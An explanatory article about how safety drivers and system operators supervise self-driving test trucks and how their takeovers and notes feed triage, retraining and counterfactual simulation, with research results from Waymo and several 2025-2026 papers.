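# Safety drivers in self-driving truck testing: what their supervision tells engineers and what it cannot

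## The people in the cab of a self-driving test truck

A self-driving truck has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Several American companies are building these systems for tractor-trailers that haul freight between cities. They test them on public highways, often with a customer's cargo in the trailer. During these tests, a licensed truck driver, called the safety driver, sits at the wheel, watches the road and the system, and takes control when something looks wrong. Engineers also use what the safety driver does and notices to change the software. The companies aim to build trucks that need nobody at the wheel. Aurora Innovation already runs such trucks in Texas. It claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*.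 Its competitor Kodiak AI was still nearing a driverless highway debut in December, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

A supervised run looks much like ordinary trucking. On 22 September 2026, Kodiak began hauling perishable goods between Fresno and a distribution center in Los Angeles, a route of about 225 miles, mostly on State Route 99 and Interstate 5. The Trucker's *Kodiak AI, DTL Transport complete first autonomous trucking deliveries* reports that a safety driver stays behind the wheel because Kodiak's California permit covers only the first of the state's three phases, testing with a driver. The later phases are testing without a driver and then commercial deployment.

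Transport Topics' *Torc Lays Out Road Map to Autonomous Truck Launch in 2027* describes a shorter trip, in which Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, took journalists around a 16-mile route in Albuquerque in a truck with a loaded trailer. The safety driver drove by hand from the research center to the interstate and switched the system on while merging. The truck then changed lanes in moderate to heavy traffic, took a cloverleaf interchange and opened a gap when a pickup cut in front of it, all without input from the driver. The driver took the controls back at the exit.

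In two press accounts, the man behind the wheel kept his hands on or just below it while the truck drove itself, so from the next lane he would have looked like he was driving. *Inside an Aurora Self-Driving Truck Testing in Texas*, in The Dallas Morning News, describes Darcy Desjarlais holding both hands just under the steering wheel of an Aurora truck doing 65 mph toward Houston, while a colleague on his right watched the road and recorded information about the route. *Ready or not, self-driving semi-trucks are coming to America’s highways* (The Washington Post, 2024) shows AJ Jenkins on the same highway, letting the wheel slide through his hands as the truck steered itself past tire debris.

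### Some terms

Developers of these trucks are aiming for Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. Torc's safety report *Innovating Safety and Efficiency* (2021) summarizes the scale. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the system continuously. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to respond when the system requests help. A Level 4 system handles the entire driving task in suitable conditions without requesting help. Level 4 describes the finished product, but a prototype may fail at any part of the driving task. A safety driver therefore watches a Level 4 prototype as continuously as a driver watches a Level 2 car, and Torc names the safety driver as the fallback until the system no longer needs one.

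An ADS's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions engineers design it for. Torc's test domain in 2021 included specific highway routes, day or night, light to moderate rain, and winds up to force 6 on the Beaufort scale. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company's domain at its commercial launch covered speeds up to 75 mph in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and the company kept its trucks off icy roads.

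A disengagement is any exit from automated mode. The ADS starts some of them. For example, when a Kodiak truck meets conditions outside its ODD, it disengages and begins slowing to a safe stop until the safety driver takes the wheel. A disengagement that the safety driver starts is a takeover. Some takeovers, like the one at the end of Torc's demonstration, are routine and do not indicate a fault.

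In driverless operation, nobody in the truck supervises the driving or stands ready to take over. After a fault, the truck has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable stop, ideally parked clear of traffic. Torc also counts a controlled stop in the lane if the truck cannot leave it, for example because of a broken axle.

Aurora requires a completed safety case before it removes the driver. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The company writes separate cases for supervised and driverless running. The supervised case relies partly on the human operators, with claims about how controllable the vehicle is and how the company hires and trains them. The driverless case has to replace those claims with evidence about the ADS. A company can therefore have an excellent argument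 for testing with a driver aboard without having one for removing the driver.

### The crew

Test trucks usually carry two people, and each company has its own names for them.

| Company | At the wheel | In the passenger seat |
|---|---|---|
| Kodiak | Safety Driver | System Operator |
| Aurora | Pilot | Co-pilot |
| Torc | Safety Driver, or "in-vehicle fallback test driver" | Safety Conductor |

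"Safety driver" and "system operator" will do for all three.

Kodiak and Aurora both require the safety driver to hold a commercial driver's license. Aurora makes the driver responsible at all times for the safety of the truck, the people in it and anyone around it. Torc certifies its drivers at four levels, and only drivers at the top level may sit at the wheel on a public road while the ADS is driving. Torc also bars the safety driver from doing any other job while the truck is moving.

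The system operator, who watches a screen and does not drive, does the other jobs. Kodiak's screen, the Visualizer, shows what the sensors have detected and what the software plans to do next. *Building a safety culture*, which Espinosa wrote as Kodiak's truck operations manager, gives an example. The system operator notices a vehicle ahead that the software has not yet identified and warns the safety driver, who gets ready to step in. By contrast, Zach Riley, an Aurora specialist who monitors the system on a laptop, told Trucking Dive in 2024 that the sensors had picked up traffic through fog before he could see it. Someone has to compare the screen with the view through the windshield to know whether the software or the human has missed something, and the safety driver is too busy watching the road to do this.

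Kodiak enforces that division with a screen protector that keeps the Visualizer out of the safety driver's view. The driver gets a dashboard light with four states (manual and not ready to engage, manual and ready, self-driving, fallback) and a different sound for each change of state, and so doesn't need to look down.

System operators also take notes. Aurora's co-pilots annotate the driving log to give engineers the context of an event. Torc's safety conductor has broader responsibilities than either of the others: keeping the run within its test conditions, monitoring the safety driver's performance, pausing or stopping the test, making sure someone captures data and notes when anything safety-relevant happens, and handling all outside communication.

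The passenger seat is not always occupied. Torc's 2021 rules required a safety conductor whenever the ADS was engaged. As Aurora prepared for its driverless launch, it began sending some trucks out with only a pilot, once a candidate version of the software performed well enough that the company no longer saw a need for a co-pilot's oversight or notes. Supervision may therefore differ quite a lot from one supervised mile to another, and the later miles, on better software, may come with fewer notes.

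Taking control is meant to be easy. An Aurora pilot can do it by turning the steering wheel or pressing the throttle or brake, as a driver would in an emergency. The Dallas Morning News lists two more ways, a manual off button and a red emergency stop. Between events, the safety drivers on that run kept a foot near the brake.

The safety driver also does the driving that the ADS cannot. At Kodiak that means everything outside the ODD, which Espinosa describes as a highway environment. The ODD expands as the software improves. On Trucking Dive's ride near Dallas, the Kodiak truck also drove itself on local streets around its terminal.

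Most of this also applies to self-driving cars, but an Aurora tractor-trailer can be 72 feet long and weigh 80,000 pounds loaded. It needs more room to stop than a car and responds differently to the driver's inputs, so the safety driver has to start a takeover earlier. Shifts consist of long stretches of highway, which are monotonous even for someone who is driving, and a supervisor has less to do.

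### Who counts as a supervisor

To tell who is supervising a truck, it is more useful to ask whether the company counts on a person to intervene in time to prevent a crash than to go by their job title.

A safety driver can stop the truck, while a system operator in the passenger seat can warn the safety driver but has none of the means of stopping the truck that Aurora describes for its pilots.

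The observer's role is harder to classify than the safety driver's, and Jenkins has done both jobs. As a safety driver helping to improve Aurora's system, he rode with his hands hovering over the wheel, ready to correct the truck. NPR's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* (2025) later describes him back in the driver's seat as an "observer", with his hands in his lap and at one point behind his head. Paccar, which builds some of Aurora's trucks, had asked for a person in that seat, according to an Axios report cited in Hoodline's *Robot Rigs Hit Texas* (2026). Aurora maintains that the observer only observes and that its system remains responsible for the driving.

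By that test, a run with an observer is driverless even though a trucker sits in the driver's seat. The test concerns what the company relies on, which may differ from what the person would do. An experienced driver who saw a crash coming might well grab the wheel, whatever the job description. Aurora told NPR that its trucks had covered more than 100,000 autonomous miles without a human intervention. If that is right, the question of whether an observer would step in did not come up in those miles, but the claim is the company's own.

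Similar job titles can also refer to different jobs. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* reports that Kodiak carried more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with a "safety observer" aboard. These observers were almost certainly safety drivers in the sense used here, because Kodiak contrasts those runs with the "unsupervised" ones it plans next, and the Kodiak driver whom a Trucking Dive reporter rode with in 2024 kept his hands over the wheel, ready to intervene.

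Remote assistance is easier to classify. Aurora's specialists watch sensor feeds from a command center and can advise a truck on situations such as an unusual road closure. The ADS acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. The specialists cannot steer or brake the truck, and nobody relies on them to prevent an imminent collision.

### Protecting and informing

A safety driver has to keep the people around the truck safe and help the engineers find out what the software does badly. Much of the time the two jobs are compatible. Jenkins remembers that Aurora's trucks used to weave from side to side within the lane, which embarrassed him because other motorists might have taken him for a rookie. A later update fixed it. A fault like that goes on for miles, so a driver can let it continue and describe it in detail, with little risk to anyone as long as the truck stays in its lane.

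When a fault could cause a crash within seconds, the safety driver may have to brake before finding out whether the ADS has failed. Suppose a car is coming down an entry ramp and the truck, at 65 mph, has not begun to slow. The truck covers about 95 feet every second, more than its own length. The ADS may be about to brake, or it may have misjudged the car's speed or failed to detect the car. If there is a system operator, the operator's screen may show that the ADS has detected the car, but there may not be time to tell the driver. The driver can find out whether the ADS will brake only by waiting. A prudent driver brakes instead, and the car merges safely.

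The log records the ADS's driving until the driver's foot touched the pedal, and the human's driving after that. From that moment, the motorist on the ramp was also reacting to a truck under human control. Engineers would get the same recording whether the takeover prevented a crash or came half a second before the ADS would have braked safely on its own.

Aurora's guidance sets a low threshold for disengaging. Pilots may take over when they believe there is a chance of an unsafe situation or that the truck is not behaving as designed. This is surely the right policy, since a late takeover can kill somebody, while an unnecessary one loses the engineers one observation. But takeovers cut short the moments that looked most dangerous to an experienced trucker, so the lost observations are not a random sample of the truck's driving.

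Engineers could learn more if safety drivers were told to wait longer before taking over, but much of the risk would fall on people in the surrounding cars, who never agreed to take part. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, has already complained to Trucking Dive that the public should not be guinea pigs. A second crew member, the system operator, can take the notes but does not remove the difficulty, because a good warning from the operator prepares the safety driver sooner, and the driver will then probably take over sooner.

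A takeover is still informative because it marks a point where a professional driver stopped trusting the machine. Aurora flags every takeover and may replay it in simulation to estimate how the ADS would have performed if the driver had not intervened. At Kodiak, the crew records its observations in an end-of-run report, or reports them straight to a fleet manager if they are safety-critical. A software triage team then reviews the run event by event.

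## How a report from the cab becomes a software change

Kodiak and Aurora have each described how they turn events in the cab into software changes. Kodiak says more about the crew, and Aurora says more about testing and release. Together, these self-reported accounts cover most of the process, though one company may skip steps that the other takes.

The following example, including what happens to the report, is invented, but the procedures come from the companies. An ADS is driving a truck at 65 mph in the right lane of a Texas interstate at night. A road crew has closed that lane ahead with a line of orange traffic barrels. The barrels don't appear on the system operator's display, and the safety driver takes over.

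### The briefing

At Kodiak, according to Espinosa, engineers and operations staff both review new code before it goes on the road. Engineers flag any code they think could affect operations, and the operations team goes through it at a daily briefing. Safety drivers and system operators can also talk one-on-one with the engineer who wrote it.

In the example, an engineer has changed a filter that discards small stationary objects, because with the previous version the truck kept braking for harmless scraps of tire. She warns the crew that the new filter might also discard cones or barrels, so the system operator knows to check the display at roadworks and won't dismiss a few missing barrels as a quirk of the screen.

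A crew warned to look for barrels probably looks less hard for other things, so it may miss effects of the software change that its author did not foresee. Kodiak's staff review the whole run afterwards, which should catch some of what the crew was not looking for.

### The warning, the takeover and the note

The system operator sees the barrels through the windshield but an empty lane on the display, and says so. The warning has to be short. *Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck* (Park, 2020) describes the shorthand that crews used at the developer TuSimple. "Left corner pocket" meant a vehicle at the truck's left rear corner, and the driver would check the mirror and confirm. IEEE Spectrum's *This Year, Autonomous Trucks Will Take to the Road* reports that TuSimple was preparing to close its American trucking business by December 2023.

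TuSimple learned the value of a script from experience. In 2017, its engineers in the right seat could see on their display when the truck was about to change lanes, and they would yell this at the driver repeatedly, an executive told FreightWaves. The company later had an automated voice announce what the truck was about to do. The voice could announce only what the software had worked out, so it could not have warned anyone about barrels that the software had missed.

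The safety driver now has to decide when to act. Aurora's pilots may take over at the first sign of trouble. Jon Rainwater, who trained drivers for Waymo's truck program in 2020, told Park that new drivers had to learn how far to let the system go before intervening. If a car came up fast from behind and looked likely to cut in, his instinct might be to brake, but he would hold the wheel loosely and keep his foot over the brake to see what the ADS would do. TuSimple was more cautious around erratic motorists and generally stopped the test. Engineers at different companies may therefore receive quite different recordings of the same kind of event, depending on how long each company told its drivers to wait.

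The truck would reach the barrels, 600 feet ahead, in a little over six seconds. The driver brakes, checks the mirror and steers into the left lane.

Once the truck is safely past, the system operator adds a time-stamped note, called an annotation, to the driving log. A useful annotation might read: "Barrels in right lane not on display. Driver took over. Arrow board working, barrels dirty, truck ahead hid the first few." The log already contains the speed and the braking, and the operator adds the reason for them and details that may help explain the fault.

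*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, says a record of a human intervention should separate the periods of machine control from those of human control, and include what triggered the takeover, what the machine proposed, what it did and the outcome. The record should also give the purpose of the human's action, because pulling a machine out of danger provides different information from showing it how to finish a task.

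In the barrel takeover, the driver braked hard to escape a situation that should never have arisen, then gave a good demonstration of how to handle a lane closure by driving smoothly past the barrels for half a mile. If engineers train the software on both parts without distinguishing them, they may teach it to brake hard at every lane closure.

### Escalation

Failing to detect a row of barrels at highway speed is clearly safety-critical, so the system operator calls the fleet manager immediately instead of leaving it for the end-of-run report. The fleet manager also has to worry about other trucks, because every truck running the same software version has the same filter.

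Aurora has a grounding policy that sets out how the company takes its test fleet off the road, finds the underlying engineering problem and puts the trucks back into service. Any employee who believes there is an unreasonable risk to safety can report the issue for potential grounding. A safety driver can therefore ask for the fleet to stop, but does not make the decision alone. Aurora gives no figures for how often anyone has used the policy.

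Employees, contractors and vendors can also file a safety concern report, which goes to a safety assurance team instead of through the driving log. The team looks for a root cause and assigns corrective actions. Crew members can use these reports to raise problems that wouldn't show up at any single moment in the log, such as a schedule that leaves too little time for briefings.

Aurora promises not to discipline anyone for submitting a safety concern. This matters because the person reporting an event was often involved in it. Aurora's trucks have dashcams that automatically flag harsh braking and distracted driving, and managers can use them to review the driver's behavior. A driver who brakes hard for barrels might trigger an alert about their own driving. If drivers believed that takeovers counted against them, they would probably take over later and report less.

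The promise covers the act of reporting, but not any mistake of the driver's own that the report reveals. Aurora says it investigates under a "just culture", an aviation term for treating honest mistakes as something to learn from while still holding people responsible for recklessness. Torc says its safety culture rests partly on reporting systems that it does not use to punish employees. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much drivers trust these promises. Aurora asks about safety in its annual employee survey but does not include the answers in its safety report.

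### Triage

Triage means sorting the logged events by severity and cause and assigning them to engineering teams. At Kodiak, the software triage team and the operations team review every run. Each week, people from software, systems, triage, product and operations go over the week's driving together. Kodiak also encourages its engineers to ride in the trucks regularly, so some will have felt the behavior they read about.

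In Waymo's truck program in 2020, when the automated driving system did something the test driver would have done differently, the technician in the cab flagged it. Engineers reviewed the incident overnight and discussed it with drivers the next day. TuSimple's drivers also worked one-on-one with engineers. The companies taught drivers enough of the engineers' vocabulary to make these conversations useful.

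The barrels rank high for severity. The cause is harder to establish, because at least three faults could have produced the same empty lane on the screen:

- The sensors may have failed to pick up the barrels, perhaps because of dirt on a lens.
- The sensors may have picked them up and the new filter discarded them.
- The software may have detected the barrels and planned a lane change, and only the display failed to draw them.

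Unlike the crew, the triage team can tell these apart by checking the raw sensor data, then the list of detected objects, then the planned path. Here the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, recorded clear reflections from the barrels, but the filter removed them. The event therefore goes to the perception team, which works on detecting objects.

A wrong diagnosis at this point could waste the crew's good work. If the triage team had blamed the display, someone would have fixed the screen, marked the report as resolved and left every truck in the fleet unable to detect barrels.

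Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to automate this search for causes, using 2,843 disengagements of self-driving cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. They point out that the root cause may come well before the takeover, and that some takeovers are casual and do not indicate a failure. Their program works backward from the takeover and examines how each nearby road user had been moving. A model trained on the driving software's past experience predicts where each of them could plausibly go next. If one goes somewhere very unlikely under those predictions, as when a cyclist darts across an intersection, the program marks the first such moment as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it classifies the takeover as casual and drops it from training.

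That rule could be dangerous for a fault like the missing barrels. The program checks the movements of objects the car has observed, so it cannot check an object the software never detected. Unless another vehicle was behaving strangely, the program would find nothing unusual and would classify a serious failure as a driver's whim. Zhou and colleagues limit their method to takeovers caused by other road users' abnormal behavior, so catching such faults was not their aim. Still, a triage team could not safely use such a program to decide which takeovers to ignore.

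Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the companies do triage. Aurora commissioned the inspection company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system in June 2024. Over two months, the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. Aurora says they verified that the system was effective. The audit is good evidence that the reporting channels and policies exist and that people know about them. To measure triage, independent engineers could, for example, diagnose a sample of takeovers and compare their findings with the company's, but Aurora does not describe the audit as including this. Good diagnosis also achieves little if managers do not act on warnings, as happened at Uber before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

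### From a cause to a new release

Before fixing the filter, the engineers need a test that the current software fails. Aurora builds what it calls perception tests from real recordings. Specialists label each object in the footage, noting, for example, that it is road debris and stationary. Engineers then run new versions of the perception software on the same recording and compare the results with the labels. In this example, a specialist would label every barrel in the taper, including the ones that the truck ahead had partly hidden.

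A single recording is a weak test because engineers could pass it with a fix that works only for the recorded scene. Aurora therefore also simulates variations of road events. It says it can test thousands of permutations of an event by changing details such as the speed, position and type of the other vehicles. In one real event, a car veered into an Aurora truck between Fort Worth and El Paso (Aurora, 2023). The ADS had started moving the truck onto the shoulder to avoid the car, but the car still hit it. The vehicle operator then took control and pulled over. Engineers later simulated other sideswipes to test whether the software would detect the collision.

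For the barrels, the variations might include rain, wider spacing, a barrel lying on its side, and a car in the left lane that prevents the truck from moving over. Engineers can also replay the original event to estimate whether the truck would have hit anything if the driver had not taken over.

Aurora describes this work as moving scenarios between categories. Before the run, dirty barrels at night were an "unknown-unsafe" scenario, meaning the ADS could not handle them and its designers did not know it. The designers learned of the problem from the report, but the scenario becomes "known-safe" only when the engineers have a countermeasure that works.

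Besides software changes, Aurora counts restrictions on where and when the system operates as countermeasures, and it uses them for icy roads. A company that needed two weeks to fix the barrel problem could tell its safety drivers to drive by hand through every lane closure until the fix was ready.

If the engineers loosen the filter so that it keeps barrels, it may also keep the scraps of tire it was meant to remove, and the truck may start braking for nothing with a car close behind it. Engineers guard against this with regression tests, which rerun scenarios that earlier versions of the software passed to check whether the change has broken anything.

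Aurora also tracks how often its trucks brake hard. One hard stop may have been the right response to a surprise, but the company investigates if the rate rises. It also keeps track of software versions and driving logs, so engineers can tell which version missed the barrels and which trucks have the corrected one.

Aurora runs automated checks on each software release. Its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, reviews the larger decisions about launching driverless trucks, such as launching on a new route. If the system passes the tests for a safety requirement, Aurora adds the results to its safety case as evidence. If the system fails, Aurora can fix the problem, reduce the risk another way, or have the board accept the risk. A fault that a crew reported and the triage team diagnosed correctly may therefore remain in the truck because the board accepted the risk.

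The truck then goes back on the road. At Waymo in 2020, drivers were briefed on any change to the programming before they started the day's work. The crew may not meet another lane closure with dirty barrels for weeks, so a closed track, where staff can arrange the barrels themselves, is a better place to confirm the fix.

The whole cycle can apparently be quick. In an older company update, *thoughts on a wild year and behind the scenes milestones*, Aurora claims to make, test and validate software improvements on the same day. In FreightWaves' *International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane*, an executive at PlusAI, another developer of self-driving trucks, gives a turnaround of "a matter of weeks". The two companies are probably talking about different kinds of change. An engineer can adjust a filter in an afternoon, but gathering and labeling thousands of examples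 of barrels and retraining a model on them takes longer.

### What people notice and what programs flag

The barrel report began with a person, but many reports do not. Aurora's crews flag scenarios the ADS could learn from, and the company says it has also automated the detection of many of them.

Programs are better than people at constant measurement. Aurora bases its safety metrics on data such as acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), distance to other road users, system faults and reaction times. A system operator couldn't tell by eye if the ADS took two tenths of a second longer to respond to a car cutting in, and no single crew would notice if hard braking became 10% more common across the fleet after a new release.

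A program can flag only what someone has defined in advance, though, and it often depends on the same detections it is supposed to check. An alert for driving too close to an object will not go off if the software has not detected the object. In the barrel example, an alert for hard braking would probably have gone off, but only because the driver braked. It would have marked the right moment but not identified the barrels as the reason for braking.

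People are particularly useful for spotting driving that is legal but still wrong. TuSimple's Chuck Price gave Park the example of a car merging onto a highway. By law, he said, the traffic already on the highway should hold a constant speed and let the merging driver fit in. But experienced drivers adjust to each other, so holding a constant speed would be discourteous driving. A trucker in the cab would notice it straight away, even though the truck would break no rule and might never come close enough to the other car to set off an alert.

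A driver's discomfort is vaguer evidence than a measured distance, and two good drivers may disagree about whether the truck moved over too early for a vehicle on the shoulder. But drivers can feel uncomfortable before anything measurable has gone wrong. If five drivers make the same complaint, an engineer can look for a measurement that captures it and write an automatic check, so that drivers no longer need to report the problem.

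### Takeovers as training data

So far, engineers have treated a takeover as a clue to a fault they must find and fix. They can also use it more directly, by training the driving model to do what the human did.

The simplest way to train a driving model on human behavior is to record good drivers and have the model imitate them. Aurora does some of this, but its system learns from expert drivers within firm encoded rules, such as stopping at red lights. Aurora's tests also compare the ADS's plan with what the expert did, for example when each would start a right turn.

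A model trained only to imitate good drivers has few examples of returning to the middle of the lane, because good drivers stay near it. If the model drifts slightly, it reaches a position that was rare in its training data, makes a larger error there, and drifts further.

In a method called DAgger, engineers address this by letting the model drive and then asking an expert what to do in the situations it reached. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the human takes over from the model and demonstrates the correction directly. A safety driver's takeovers are demonstrations of the same kind, and the driver's presence also makes it tolerable to let an imperfect model make mistakes on a public road.

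Shadow testing, which TuSimple used in 2020, avoids that risk. The human drives while the ADS runs in the background and records what it would have done. In the barrel example, the log would show the human changing lanes early while the ADS planned to go straight on, and the truck would not have come near a barrel. But because the human controls the truck, the ADS never has to recover from its own errors, and engineers learn little about errors that build up gradually.

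PlusAI also feeds its trucks' data back into training. Since November 2025, trucks with its software have hauled freight between Temple and Laredo in Texas with safety drivers aboard, and in early results the ADS covered about 92% of the route. Amisha Vadalia, who leads commercialization at PlusAI, told FreightWaves that all the data the company collects goes into its "machine learning loop", but she did not separate takeovers from the rest. Safety drivers presumably drove most of the remaining 8% by hand, so the loop should contain plenty of human driving. PlusAI's latest update improved how the trucks handle construction zones, which are common on that route, but FreightWaves does not say whether takeovers contributed.

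Recordings of takeovers are awkward training data because they include the mistake that led to the takeover. When a safety driver brakes for barrels blocking a lane, the truck has already been heading toward them for several seconds. A model that imitates the whole recording learns to hold 65 mph toward a closed lane and then brake hard. If engineers keep only the part after the takeover, the model learns how to escape the situation but not how to avoid it.

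Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to solve this with 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covered the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it. Navigation mistakes and lane changes accounted for more than two thirds of the raw takeovers, and obstacle avoidance for 22%.

Their main idea was to move the human's correction earlier. Suppose *p*(*s*) is the car's recorded position *s* seconds from now. The shifted path puts the car at *p*(*s* + Δ) − *p*(Δ). The car starts from where it is now but makes the movements it actually made Δ seconds later. Ren and colleagues used shifts of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. For the truck in the example, the largest shift would start the correction nearly 240 feet sooner.

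A shifted path may no longer fit the road. A turn that begins two seconds early may take the car over the curb, and some of the shifted paths did leave the drivable area. The researchers therefore mixed the shifted paths with the model's own plans and random variations of those plans, and trained a second model to score all the candidates. They replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when a candidate scored clearly higher.

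They tested the result on scenes reconstructed from takeovers kept out of the training data. A run counted as a success if the car passed automated checks, including those for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and curbs.

| Situation | Scenes | Original model | Direct imitation of takeovers | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
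| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Direct imitation helped overall, so a model can learn even from imperfect takeovers. It did slightly worse than the original model when another vehicle cut in or an obstacle blocked the way, but the percentages work out to differences of only five scenes and one scene, respectively, which could easily be chance. The full method did better than direct imitation in every category.

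Moving the corrections earlier was not enough by itself. When Ren and colleagues kept the shifted corrections but left out the random variations of the model's plans, the success rate fell to about 73%, below direct imitation. Replacing about a third of the recorded paths also worked better than replacing many more. The surrounding traffic in these tests followed its recorded movements regardless of what the car did, so the scores don't reflect how other drivers would have reacted to earlier braking. The tests also used cars, mostly in situations that a truck on an interstate seldom meets.

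This method might not have fixed the problem with the barrels either. Ren and colleagues retrained only the part of the model that plans the path and left the part that processes the sensor data unchanged. If the sensor-processing part discards the barrels, the planner can't respond to them, however early the braking starts in the training example. Engineers therefore still have to triage a report before using it for training.

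In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train a model on the moments before a takeover. The model puts its next action into words before it drives. Nobody has recorded a correct driving action for the second before the takeover, so they give the model a correct sentence instead, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. Average time to collision, the time left before an impact if everyone holds their course, was 11.76% longer than with the model they started from. They tested this only in a simulator, where the takeovers came from a rule-based program with perfect information about the simulated world. The program followed its rules, such as stepping in when it predicted a collision within one second, more consistently than real drivers would.

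Some human takeovers do not correct anything. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier study of ordinary drivers in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary adjustments to suit the drivers' preferences. Safety drivers have professional training and instructions, so the share is probably lower for them. But drivers told to take over at the first doubt will sometimes do so when the ADS is driving well. A model that learns from all of these takeovers will drive too cautiously and brake too much, which is a problem for other motorists. The system operator can write "Driver preferred more room, no fault seen" in a few seconds, and that note may keep a bad example out of the training data.

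### Fewer notes on better software

Co-pilots write fewer notes as the software improves, because Aurora does some runs of strong release candidates, versions that may become the final one, without a co-pilot. Co-pilots still work on development and on new routes, so the fleet includes trucks with a safety driver and a co-pilot, trucks with only a safety driver, and driverless trucks.

It makes sense to use co-pilots on new routes rather than mature ones, because a co-pilot who could write pages on a new route might watch a screen for hours on a mature one and write almost nothing. Automated flagging also makes up for some of the observations lost on mature routes.

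If nobody is in the passenger seat when the truck reaches the barrels, the log still records a takeover, and the driver can explain it at the end of the run. The triage team loses the observation that the barrels were missing from the display, but it can reconstruct that from the data. If the software detects the barrels late, at 300 feet rather than 900, and still manages to change lanes, the driver may feel nothing worse than a brisk lane change. With no takeover to flag and nobody watching the display, the near miss goes unreported unless an engineer has written an automatic check for late detections.

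A drop in annotations on a release candidate can mean that the software has improved or that fewer people are writing annotations, and usually both are true. To separate the two effects, a company could put co-pilots back on a random sample of single-operator runs and count the events they report that the automatic checks missed.

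## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

When the safety driver in the barrel example braked, the truck stayed out of the closed lane, so the engineers could not see what it would have done on its own. The filter had discarded the barrels, so the truck would probably have driven into them. But the ADS might still have detected them at closer range, or followed the truck ahead into the left lane. The company should ground its fleet if the truck would have gone through the barrels toward the road crew, but if it would have moved over in time, fixing the filter can wait until next week.

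Engineers use counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened if the human had not taken over. They replay the logged event on a computer and let the ADS keep driving from the moment of the takeover. Aurora may replay any takeover this way, and has used such replays in its Autonomy Performance Indicator, a measure of how much its trucks drove without needing help. The most complete public account of the method comes from Waymo and covers cars rather than trucks.

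### The replay, step by step

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover. Engineers start the simulator with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. They feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software and simulate how the car would have moved. The other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated car overlaps with one of them, the takeover may have prevented a collision.

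An overlap between two vehicles in the replay doesn't prove that they would have collided without the takeover, because the people in the recording were reacting to a car under human control. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind drives through it because it repeats its recorded motion. In reality, the driver behind had no reason to slow, but would have braked if the Waymo car had kept slowing.

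When the simulated car's path overlaps another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaces the recorded path with a model of how people avoid collisions. The simulated person notices that the situation has departed from what they expected, takes some time to respond, and then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated these models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, and uses different ones for cyclists, pedestrians and drivers of heavy trucks. If the two still collide, engineers estimate the severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

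If the simulated truck doesn't hit anything, engineers can grade how close it came. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades each run by its shortest time to collision. A time of zero is a crash, anything up to half a second is a near-crash, and three milder grades follow. The cutoffs are a choice, and a company that set the near-crash limit at one second would report more near-crashes from the same logs.

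The barrels would be hard to replay because the ADS missed them. If the engineers build the simulated road from the list of objects the ADS detected, the truck will drive down an empty lane and the replay will show no conflict. The engineers have to place the barrels in the simulated world using the raw lidar data, then run the faulty filter on that data so that the ADS misses them again.

### Waymo's 47 contacts

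Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019, and added 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. All the roads had speed limits of 45 mph or less. The team counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and found 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

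| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag deployed in some vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

No event reached the two higher severity classes. Of the 17 events with a meaningful chance of injury, 13 came from simulation, so someone who read only the record of real crashes would have missed most of them. (Two of the 29 simulated contacts had also been real ones. The operator had taken over before the impact, and the replay came out somewhat worse than what happened.)

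The real and simulated contacts were also of different kinds. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 actually happened, and in nearly all of those another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. Of the 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 happened only in simulation. An operator can brake for a car that pulls out ahead but can do very little about a driver behind who fails to stop at a red light. The crash record of a supervised fleet therefore contains few of the crashes that operators are good at preventing, which are the ones a company most needs to know about before it removes the operators.

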